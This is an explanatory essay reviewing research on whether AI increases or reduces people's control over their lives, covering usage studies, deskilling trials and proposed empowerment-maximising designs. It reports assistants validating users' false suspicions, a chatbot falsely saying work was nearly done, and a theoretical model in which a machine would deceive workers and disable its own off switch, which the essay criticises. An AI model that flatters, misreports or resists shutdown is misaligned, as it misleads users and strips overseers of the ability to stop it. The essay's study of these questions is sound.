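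Davidson thinks people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that reliably shared human aims. He also suggests that everyone could have an AI system to represent their political interests, which might help people who have no time for meetings. Davidson cares whether the decisions are good for people and are what they would have wanted, but empowerment also requires that people can change the arrangement. An AI representative that voted well on a worker's behalf would empower her only if she could find out how it voted, correct it and dismiss it.

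Gains can also cancel out when everyone has them. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe how AI makes it easier to apply for jobs, so employers receive more applications and use AI to filter them. Each applicant can do more than before, but none has an advantage over the others, and a program now makes a choice that a person used to make.

### Ownership, exit and skill

Whether a capable machine increases a person's control depends heavily on whom it works for. The same program could show a driver how the company scores him or show the company how little it could pay him before he quit. *From Automation to Augmentation* adds that access to expert knowledge flattens a hierarchy only if workers also gain authority to act on it. The driver doesn't benefit from the program's expertise if its analysis goes to his supervisor.

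Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own enough capital to earn a significant income from it. If wages disappeared, everyone else would depend on the owners or on the state, unless taxes or shared ownership gave them an income that neither could easily withdraw.

The price of deciding for oneself also shows how much power a machine's owner has over its users. If the machine is right 97 per cent of the time, its owner could take up to $22 from the woman on each decision, through fees or by steering her towards worse choices, before she would do better on her own. If a rival machine is right 95 per cent of the time and costs nothing, she does better by switching once the owner takes more than $2. Being able to switch easily to a slightly worse machine therefore protects her much better than being free to decide alone. But switching may mean losing years of stored preferences,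 and someone who depends on a benefits agency has no rival agency to switch to, so she needs a say in the system.

Skill determines how well people can manage without the machine. If the woman is so out of practice that she is right only 60 per cent of the time, going back to deciding for herself costs her $42 instead of $22. Each person could accept this loss of skill as a fair exchange for better decisions, but Acemoglu and colleagues show how it could harm everyone. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of the person's own situation, such as when they will need the money. People gain both through the same effort, and some of what they learn adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a physician who, by working through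 a difficult diagnosis, helps her patient and also adds a little to medical understanding.

When AI advises people about their own situations, they have less reason to learn for themselves. Their decisions may still improve at first, but the general knowledge that both they and the AI depend on slowly shrinks. In a theoretical model of this process, general knowledge eventually disappears if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort to learn sharply enough. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice can leave people worse off in the long run. Better sharing of what people learn makes this loss less likely.

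*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that the collapse happens only if effort falls sharply. The basic model also assumes that machines add nothing to general knowledge, which is now too pessimistic because AI systems can make discoveries. When Acemoglu and colleagues let machines produce some knowledge without human effort, part of the stock survives. But knowledge that only machines can use wouldn't help the woman judge whether her machine still served her interests, or help a group of workers write a rule to replace the one their software follows.

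## Are people who use AI gaining or losing control today?

People who use AI every day mostly say it has given them more control over their lives, and they can do more than before on many tasks. But researchers have also found that some learners finish their work without learning from it, some people become more confident while following wrong answers, and a small share of users let an assistant judge their partners and write their messages. Hardly any of this research covers whether users have a say in how the AI behaves.

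### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025, for signs of situational disempowerment. The term covers false beliefs, value judgments that aren't a person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the transcripts. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest from none to severe.

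The ratings cover three kinds of potential distortion. An assistant could distort users' view of reality, for example by agreeing that their relatives and the police are conspiring to stalk them. It could distort their value judgments if they ask it to decide whether a partner is "toxic" and accept its answer. And it could distort their actions if they let it make personal decisions for them. Some users seem to have sent romantic messages exactly as the assistant wrote them, and it also told them how many hours to wait before sending one.

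Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Even at that low rate of 0.076 per cent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent for health and for society and culture. It was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up some 40 per cent of all conversations. Rates were also higher among users who were in distress, emotionally attached to the assistant or dependent on it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

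In most of the worrying conversations, users asked for the response they got. Claude emphatically agreed with users' suspicions more often than it invented facts, which was rare. Users then built on that agreement. People who wanted moral verdicts or ready-made messages usually asked for them directly and seldom objected to the answer.

The ratings are rough. In a test against human raters, the larger model came within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time. But there are only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every rating except "severe". The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the exact rates.

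### Why potential isn't proof of harm

A man who asks Claude to write an apology may never send it, or may send it and mean it. One group of users consulted Claude about almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first, and some said their brain couldn't "hold structure alone". The researchers rated this as severe dependency. That may be right for some of them, but someone whose disability makes planning difficult might be getting support that lets her run her own life.

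Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent (roughly 270), users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and later told Claude "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to say so, and people who believe in a conspiracy don't know they have been misled.

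To look for a trend, the researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people may have had fewer ordinary failures to report as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, so troubling conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. The rise began around the time Anthropic released two new models, but it was gradual, and the data don't show what caused it.

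### What daily users say they have gained

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. The researchers, from Google and the consultancy Gemic, got to know the participants instead of classifying transcripts from strangers. Between April and July 2025, the participants kept video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Most said that AI had made them more able to shape their lives, in five ways.

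| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Identifying a part of a broken door from a photograph |
| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Organising ideas about philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage feelings | Calming down enough to judge a situation |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Preparing for an interview by comparing personality profiles |
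| Structural | Navigate and influence institutions | Learning enough about autism to question a son's clinicians |

Participants reported fewer structural gains than any other kind, and most of the examples involved finding a way through a system rather than changing it. One German participant, an actor and support worker, felt powerless over what AI would do to society: "I can't stop it."

Serious mistakes didn't put people off using AI. A business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to prepare the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice from AI said his trust couldn't be broken "because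 I never had it in the first place". Beacock and colleagues conclude that people judged AI more by how it made them feel about their own abilities than by how reliable it was.

People whose lives were unstable gained the most. One woman had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called her chatbot her advisor and "big sister", and credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. By contrast, a teacher with a strong network of friends used AI mainly for paperwork and felt only that he worked more efficiently.

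Sharma and colleagues found more potential for disempowerment among vulnerable users, while Beacock and colleagues found the strongest sense of empowerment among people with little support. Some people could belong to both groups, which makes the two studies harder to reconcile than their different methods suggest. If an assistant tells a woman that her partner is abusive and she leaves him, a classifier may record that she let a machine make a moral judgment for her, while she remembers taking control of her life. Which description is right depends on whether the partner was abusive and whether she wanted to leave, and neither research team could check.

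Beacock and colleagues also chose people who used AI every day, so anyone who had tried it, felt worse and stopped was unlikely to take part. Participants sometimes gave AI credit that may belong elsewhere. For example, a woman who changes her diet, job and relationship within a year has usually done much of the work herself.

### Gains at work

Some people can use AI to do work that was previously beyond them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9 per cent described work of this kind. Another 12.4 per cent described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing AI agents, and 45 per cent described doing familiar work faster. The question asked about gains, so the answers can't show how common losses are, but being able to take on new work is a real gain.

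People's own reports that AI makes them faster are not always reliable. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has since improved so much that the slowdown has probably disappeared, but people may still be bad at judging how much time it saves them.

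### Learning with an assistant that knows the answer

Being able to do more with AI is different from learning to do more. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

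The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17 per cent, and Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations, so in a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had worked without AI would score higher roughly seven times in ten. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant.

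Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent. Four who kept asking it to find or fix their errors were slowest and averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts, but wrote the code and fixed the errors themselves, averaged 65 per cent and were the second-fastest group. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better programmers may simply have been the ones who chose to ask about concepts.

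The largest gap between people with and without AI was in debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. This is probably because people without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while those with AI typically ran into one. Losing this skill is a problem because someone who supervises an AI programmer mainly needs to recognise when its code is wrong.

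The trial lasted about an hour, and the researchers told participants to work as fast as they could, so it can't show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write code with less human involvement to reduce learning further. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. The website doesn't enforce limits on AI, but two major international contests ban it and supervise entrants in person. Yao's results are consistent with those contests admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice, even though both groups can submit equally good work on the website.

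### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Experts could also lose skills they already have. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI after they had become used to it.

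*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a wide margin of error, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the study did not assign patients at random. Doctors may, for example, have started using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the detection rate in examinations without it.

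A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
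|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that these doctors were neither better nor worse afterwards than at the start. But doctors early in their careers normally improve over a year or two of practice, so AI could have slowed their learning even though their results didn't get worse. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a smaller version of the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

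Patients may benefit overall even if some deskilling is real. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of examinations with AI and 46.6 per cent without. If a hospital had both this 12.5-point gain with AI and the Polish loss of six points without it, its doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall by using AI in more than about a third of examinations. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had come to depend on AI and then had to work without it.

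### More confident, whether or not the AI is right

Experiments on judgment raise a different worry, that people stop thinking about an answer once a machine has given one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this *cognitive surrender*. They distinguish it from handing over a task strategically, as when someone uses a calculator but would still notice an absurd result.

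In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult an AI assistant that had secret instructions to give the tempting answer some of the time. In the first experiment, people consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time.

That figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Although the assistant was wrong half the time, people with access to it got about 51 per cent of all puzzles right, compared with 46 per cent for those without, because it helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong.

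But the assistant made people much more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who had received more wrong advice. This matters for control because a person who feels sure of an answer has little reason to check it or look for another source.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, but both are often missing outside a laboratory. Someone who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband has a lot at stake, but she won't find out immediately whether the answer was right.

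### Testing the assistants

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) tests AI assistants instead of the people who use them. AI models write simulated requests and grade the replies on six kinds of behaviour: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. The assistants gave low to moderate support for users' agency overall, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but were the worst at avoiding manipulation of values. More capable models weren't consistently more supportive.

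The benchmark is useful for comparing products because every assistant gets the same requests, whereas different chatbots attract different users. But it can't measure whether a good reply helps the user. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, everyone in the AI group had the same assistant, and some learned far more than others. An assistant could score well for encouraging learning by adding explanations that its users never read.

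### Is losing a skill losing control?

Sharma and colleagues don't define people as disempowered just because they lose a skill, as when a navigator who has GPS forgets how to steer by the stars, except when they need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

Debugging seems to fall under this exception. A programmer who can't tell whether an AI's code works no longer has an accurate view of her own product. A doctor's skill at spotting adenomas is a harder case. With AI he may spot more than he ever did alone, so his view of the patient's bowel improves even if his unaided skill declines. But he may lose the ability to notice what the AI has missed.

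The GPS example also works less well because the United States government controls the satellites. Until 2000, the government deliberately made the signal less accurate for civilians. A foreign captain who could navigate only by GPS would usually have known her position accurately enough, but she would have had no influence over that accuracy. Sharma and colleagues' definition excludes this dependence because it doesn't count limits that the world places on a person. But the dependence matters if empowerment means choice and control over the arrangements people live under, because a captain who can also use a sextant can more easily refuse GPS or do without it.

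Not everyone on a ship needs to know how to navigate by the stars. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation in 1998 and brought lessons back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS. A ship is reasonably safe if a few officers can use a sextant and practise now and then. Similarly, a hospital could have some doctors regularly work without AI, and a software company could have some programmers still find errors by hand. Most people could then give up the skill without the group losing control. But the group has to plan for this, because each person has good reason to leave the practice to others.

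### Feeling capable, being capable and having a say

People are unreliable judges of their own ability. METR's programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and Shaw and Nave's participants gained much more confidence than accuracy. But in the coding trial, people who had worked without AI said they had learned more, and they were right. Several who had used it said they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention. People may be better at judging how much they have learned than whether an answer is right.

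Feeling or being capable doesn't give users a say over the assistant. For most users, the most direct influence is probably the thumbs-up button, because developers often use ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. They also did so more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but less often when they had acted against their own values, probably because many had noticed and regretted it.

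An assistant trained on these ratings alone could learn to encourage false beliefs that users like and don't recognise as false. In practice the effect may be weaker. Developers often use a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented requests designed to draw out disempowering answers. When it chose the best of up to 32 answers to each request, it picked disempowering ones about as often as random choice would, so it neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

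A thumbs up gives users little say. The user is rating one conversation, usually without knowing what the developer will do with the rating, and she never gets to consider how the assistant should treat everyone. She can leave, though. One of Beacock and colleagues' participants, a salesman, switched to a rival chatbot when his usual one got stuck, and the rival solved his problem immediately.

Almost everyone in these studies used AI for their own purposes, and most could have stopped or switched products. A driver whose employer bought the scheduling software can do neither. He may become very good at predicting his shifts and feel more capable as a result, but he gains no say over the software's rules.

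## Can systems be designed to keep people empowered, and at whose expense?

A driver can learn to predict his scheduling software, but he can influence it only if someone designs it to let him. Some researchers would surround the machine with institutions, such as programs that represent each person's wishes, simulations for testing new rules, and local bodies that make decisions. Others would give the machine the goal of increasing people's power. Few of these designs have been tried with real users. A machine that empowers its user can also leave the people around her with less control.

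### A program on the patient's side

Emergency department staff use triage to decide whom to treat first. In DAiSY, a research project at the University of York, a robot takes patients' vital signs and passes them to triage software. Patients can register with the robot or queue for a nurse. *Human empowerment in self-adaptive socio-technical systems* (Boltz, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how people could keep some control over software that keeps changing.

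In their design, a patient deals only with a *connector*, a program she controls entirely. It stores her preferences and negotiates for her. A *mediator* compares her wishes with those of other patients and clinicians, applies the law, and bargains with the triage software. An outside auditor, in this case an ethics committee, takes no part in the exchange but checks that every component works properly. For example, a woman with a sprained wrist could tell her connector that she would let elderly patients go first. The mediator could then move her behind those whose medical priority was similar to hers or lower. Clinicians would also have connectors, where they could record their views on overtime or on how the hospital uses productivity figures.

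The triage software would keep no profile of the patient and would have to request what it needs from the mediator. This protects her better than a privacy setting inside the hospital's own program, provided the mediator really is hers. Boltz and colleagues leave open who would own and run it. If the hospital did, it could decide which preferences she can express.

The connector also gives her control only over how the rules apply to her. She can give up her place in the queue, but she can't propose a different triage rule. Boltz and colleagues hope that people and software could adapt to changes without being explicitly aware of them or formally approving them. That would spare a patient in pain a series of consent forms, but she can't exercise choice over a change she doesn't know about. Their connector would at least explain decisions to her.

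They also want a fallback that involves the automated system as little as possible, or blocks it altogether. In the hospital, this could be the queue for the nurse, which might protect a frightened patient better than any negotiation between programs. They had neither built nor tested the rest of the design.

### Trying out a rule before living under it

Mertzani and Pitt designed a tool for changing the rules themselves. A program simulates a community, charts its scores on their five dimensions of individual empowerment and six properties of community health, and highlights the dimension that has been falling fastest. The user can then write a new rule, or ask a language model for one and edit it. After the simulation runs for 25 rounds, she sees the new scores and can keep the rule, replace it, or start again with the same rules in a different order.

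Workers in the shared office could use such a tool to test a rule that sets the heating to suit whoever is present. Before adopting the rule, they might discover that the first person to arrive usually gets her way.

They can't learn this from the existing tool, because its simulated community has no heating and the program scores each rule by its keywords. In one demonstration, the user typed "I do not know" as the new rule and ignored later warnings, and the community stayed disempowered. In another, the user changed the rules so often that none had time to work. Mertzani and Pitt conclude that the tool needs committed and patient users. That may be true, but both results follow from how they programmed the simulation. It has so far involved only artificial agents, but they plan field trials and suggest shared housing as one place to use the tool.

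A realistic version would give considerable influence to whoever built the model of the community. The language model could also steer the group through the rules it proposed, much as a program that drafts three policies can steer a minister. Letting people write their own rules reduces this risk, though some people would be better at this than others. *Self-governing systems* treats the ability to propose new arrangements as unequally distributed and politically contested, and asks who gets to innovate and with which tools.

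### Many centres of government

*The Architecture of Re-Empowerment* proposes dividing power among many bodies. It combines *polycentric* governance with ethically run digital platforms and collaboration between people and AI that draws on deep social knowledge. An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) defines polycentricity as recognising several decision-making authorities and involving them all. The editorial pairs this with *subsidiarity*, the principle that people should make decisions as close as possible to where the effects will be felt.

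The workers on one floor might set their own temperature, while all the building's tenants decided about the boiler and the city limited emissions. If the office staff left the cleaners out of the decision on their floor, the cleaners could complain at the tenants' meeting. No single manager would control everything, and one floor could try a rule that others could copy if it worked.

But each additional body needs people to attend its meetings, and the bodies may disagree about who decides what. A strict energy limit for the building could leave the workers on each floor with nothing to choose. Control could become centralised again if all the bodies bought their software from the same supplier, which could then change the rules everywhere with one update.

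People have used technology of this general kind. Fischli and Muldoon, in *Empowering Digital Democracy*, draw on two EU-funded projects, D-CENT and DECODE, that produced platforms for citizen participation and public digital infrastructure. D-CENT ran pilots in Spain, Iceland and Finland, and DECODE in Barcelona and Amsterdam. These projects are better evidence than any simulation that people can use such platforms, but they didn't test whether a community could govern software that supervises its members.

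### Machines that aim to increase people's options

An assistant usually has to guess what its user wants, and a wrong guess can leave her worse off than no help. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) simulated a person on a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, the person reached hers only half the time. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the square she wanted, and she then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further clue about her goal.

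The researchers avoided this by having the assistant increase the number of positions that the person and the blocks could end up in, without guessing her goal. This is a simple form of channel-capacity empowerment. She succeeded every time, in 4.8 steps on average. With an assistant that knew her goal was one of two squares, she also succeeded every time but needed only about 2.6 steps.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. Players shared the controls with an AI copilot that couldn't see the site. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that was also rewarded for keeping many positions within reach. The second copilot mainly kept the craft steady, which somewhat reduced the players' control over moving left and right.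 Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with it and 3.6 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

When the researchers weighted the reward for options too heavily, the copilot overrode the players and hovered. The craft could still go almost anywhere while it hovered, but landing would leave it no options. People, however, want options partly so that they can eventually choose one and give up the rest.

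*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) adapts the approach to language models that help people write programs. The method trains a model to fill in predictable text and leave the rest to the programmer. It finds the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the assistant would suggest 13 words if each successive word had a 95 per cent chance of being what the programmer would have written, because the chance of getting 14 right is just under half. If the programmer then had to choose between several designs and no next word had more than a 30 per cent chance, the assistant would suggest nothing. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time.

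This division of labour is attractive because it spares the programmer routine typing and leaves them the decisions, but a predictable choice can still be important. If most heating programs minimise energy use, the assistant may fill in that target automatically, even though it is the line the office workers would most want someone to question. Only the programmer can delete it, because the workers never see the suggestion.

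### The person next to the user

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager whose scheduling assistant keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms and the best times. This makes it harder for her team to organise their own work. Nobody told the assistant to hinder them, but its objective doesn't take this effect into account.

To study this, Yang and her colleagues simulated a user and a bystander on a five-by-five grid. Both moved towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, and an assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, either by increasing her control over where she ended up or by inferring her goal. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected her own position, and compared this with when the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts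 for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's control | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

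The bystander lost control in several ways. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal until the end. In another, she started behind a box in a corner and the assistant left her there because freeing her never helped the user. An assistant that could freeze her did so repeatedly when she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect the goal-inferring assistant treated her movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to freeze her because its calculations already assumed she would move at random.

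The paper counts any loss of control, so these percentages measure how often the bystander lost control, not how much she lost. An assistant equally likely to help or harm her would score about 50 per cent. Most of the results therefore show that harm is common, but not that it is more common than accidental help. The 96 per cent is clearly worse than chance. The 27 per cent may look better than it should, because an assistant acting at random would presumably also freeze the bystander sometimes, which makes it an easy standard to beat.

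Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's control. They used 110 other layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. With the new objective, the bystander's control rose in 52 per cent of those 106 and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. The researchers gave both people equal weight and acknowledge that no weighting is obviously correct. A simple sum would also let the assistant take all of the bystander's control if the user gained slightly more than the bystander lost.

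### Adding up power so that the weakest count most

Heitzig and Potham propose a different way to add up power. They start with each person's goal-attainment power in bits, $I_h$, and combine the scores as follows:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The number $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. Suppose $\xi$ is 1. Two people with 1 bit each contribute one half each, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0. If one has 2 bits and the other has none, the sum is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 and the score is about −0.32. Both pairs have 2 bits in total, but the equal pair scores higher. Giving the stronger person more power can't make up the difference, because the person with none still contributes 1, which keeps the score below 0.

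The protection is weaker in larger groups. With $\xi$ at 1, three workers with 1 bit each score about −0.58. If the machine takes away one worker's last bit and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the score rises to −0.32, so the machine would leave one worker without any choice. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to $k$ other people can make up for one person's loss of her last bit as long as $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$. To protect one driver against gains to 199 colleagues, $\xi$ would have to be at least about 7.6. A right would normally protect him without anyone having to count the colleagues who might benefit.

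The score also depends on whom the designers include, because every additional person lowers it, even someone with plenty of power. One worker with 2 bits gives a score of 2, but adding a second worker with 2 bits lowers it to 1. A supplier could therefore make its heating software look better by leaving the evening cleaners out of the model, and keeping them warm would then do nothing to raise the software's score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts may be hard.

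The formula combines the scores over time in a similar way, so that a period of very little power counts heavily, and it also penalises uncertainty. The machine wouldn't always choose the action with the highest long-term score. If one action were worth 1 bit more than another, the machine might choose the better one eight times as often. This randomness is a precaution, because any formula will miss some aspects of power, and a machine that always maximised the score could damage whatever the formula left out.

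### How such a machine would behave

Heitzig and Potham predict the machine's behaviour from small mathematical models and, for some behaviours, from informal reasoning. They haven't tested these predictions on people. The machine would offer as many options as a person could handle without making too many mistakes. If it had only three buttons to assign, it could sort the person's possible goals into three groups and have each button trigger the behaviour that best served one group.

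The system would sometimes ask for confirmation to catch mistakes. It would also sometimes ask before doing something irreversible, because obeying at once would remove the person's chance to change her mind. It would still obey eventually, because otherwise she couldn't reach the goal. A person who makes more mistakes should get more requests for confirmation, but only up to a point, since she may also fail to confirm a command she meant.

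The machine would also make binding commitments about its own behaviour. For example, office software might commit to keeping the temperature above 19 degrees until six o'clock, so that a worker could plan her day around it. People can use a machine better when they know what it will do. Heitzig and Potham's proof covers one perfectly rational person, but this reason for making commitments applies more widely. A machine that increased only channel capacity would have no such reason to commit itself, since that measure does not depend on what people expect.

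Their machine might also deceive people. Suppose five workers share an energy budget, and each exceeds it because she expects the others to. The machine could give all of them more power over the temperature by falsely telling each that the others were keeping to the budget. Each worker would then have an inaccurate belief, which is one form of situational disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the machine for differences between what people believe about one another and what its model predicts.

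### Pausing and destroying the machine

Heitzig and Potham also analyse a machine that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. A working pause button gives the person an extra bit of power, because she can choose whether to use it, but she loses the machine's help while it is paused. They conclude that the machine would usually leave the pause button enabled, unless it predicted that she would pause it too often or its help was worth too much. It would usually disable the destroy button, because using that button would end the machine's help permanently.

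Under Heitzig and Potham's objective, the more helpful a machine is, the less reason it has to keep its pause button working. Suppose its help adds $d$ bits to one person's power, and the settings that penalise inequality between people and over time are both 1. The machine should then keep the button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about $1/(2^d-1)$. This limit is one in 3 if its help is worth 2 bits, one in 31 for 5 bits, and about one in 1,000 for 10 bits. Their own example gives a higher limit of about one in 11 for 10 bits, but it uses the number of bits where their objective requires 2 to the power of that number.

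This fits badly with a right to take back what one has delegated. As people rely on a machine and forget how to manage without it, its help becomes more valuable, which gives the machine a stronger reason to disable its off button. People would lose the ability to stop it just as they became most dependent on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest designing the machine to assume that it might break down or start working against people. That would encourage it to keep people capable of managing alone, but the machine would still decide whether they could switch it off.

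There are good reasons to stop one person from destroying a machine that others need. A hospital, for example, can stop visitors from switching off its ventilators by locking doors and requiring two members of staff for a shutdown, which keeps the final decision with people. But the machine in Heitzig and Potham's model would disable the button even if its only user had thought carefully and wanted to live without the machine. It treats the power to get rid of it as one more option to weigh against the rest. If the user has a right to withdraw, that option should have priority even when using it leaves her with fewer others.

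Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, takes the opposite approach. According to a report that month in *THE Journal*, the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This fits a right to control better, because a person's ability to stop the machine doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of how useful it is to her.

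But requiring a model to accept shutdown doesn't give everyone affected by it the power to shut it down. The employer might be able to stop the scheduling software when the drivers can't, or might stop it against their wishes. Microsoft also hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. A company can change a code it wrote itself, so the drivers would need a contract or a law to hold the company to it.

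### Who would pay for it?

The manager with the scheduling assistant has little reason to buy one that also protects her team. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, protecting the bystander made the assistant less useful to its user, so a supplier that did this might be selling its customer a worse product. The team members are worse off with the ordinary assistant, but they don't choose it. Some managers would accept fewer meetings at convenient times for their colleagues' sake. If a manager wouldn't, the team needs a rule that binds the manager or the supplier.

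Heitzig and Potham describe a version of their objective that could serve as such a rule. The machine would pursue its user's goals but avoid actions it expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. The assistant could then book meeting rooms for the manager until the harm to her team outweighed what she gained. Someone would still have to choose the objective's settings and make sure the machine's model included the team. If the supplier did this alone, it would decide how much control the team could lose.

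The institutional designs also depend on duties. The hospital has to let patients' connectors negotiate with its software, and the auditor needs access to the system and the authority to have faults corrected. An employer has to adopt the rule its workers chose in the simulation. Boltz and colleagues compare connectors to the means citizens use to exercise their rights, and auditors to ethics committees and watchdogs. But a citizen can go to court when an official ignores her rights. If the triage software ignores a patient's connector, she can only queue for the nurse, and the hospital may no longer have one.

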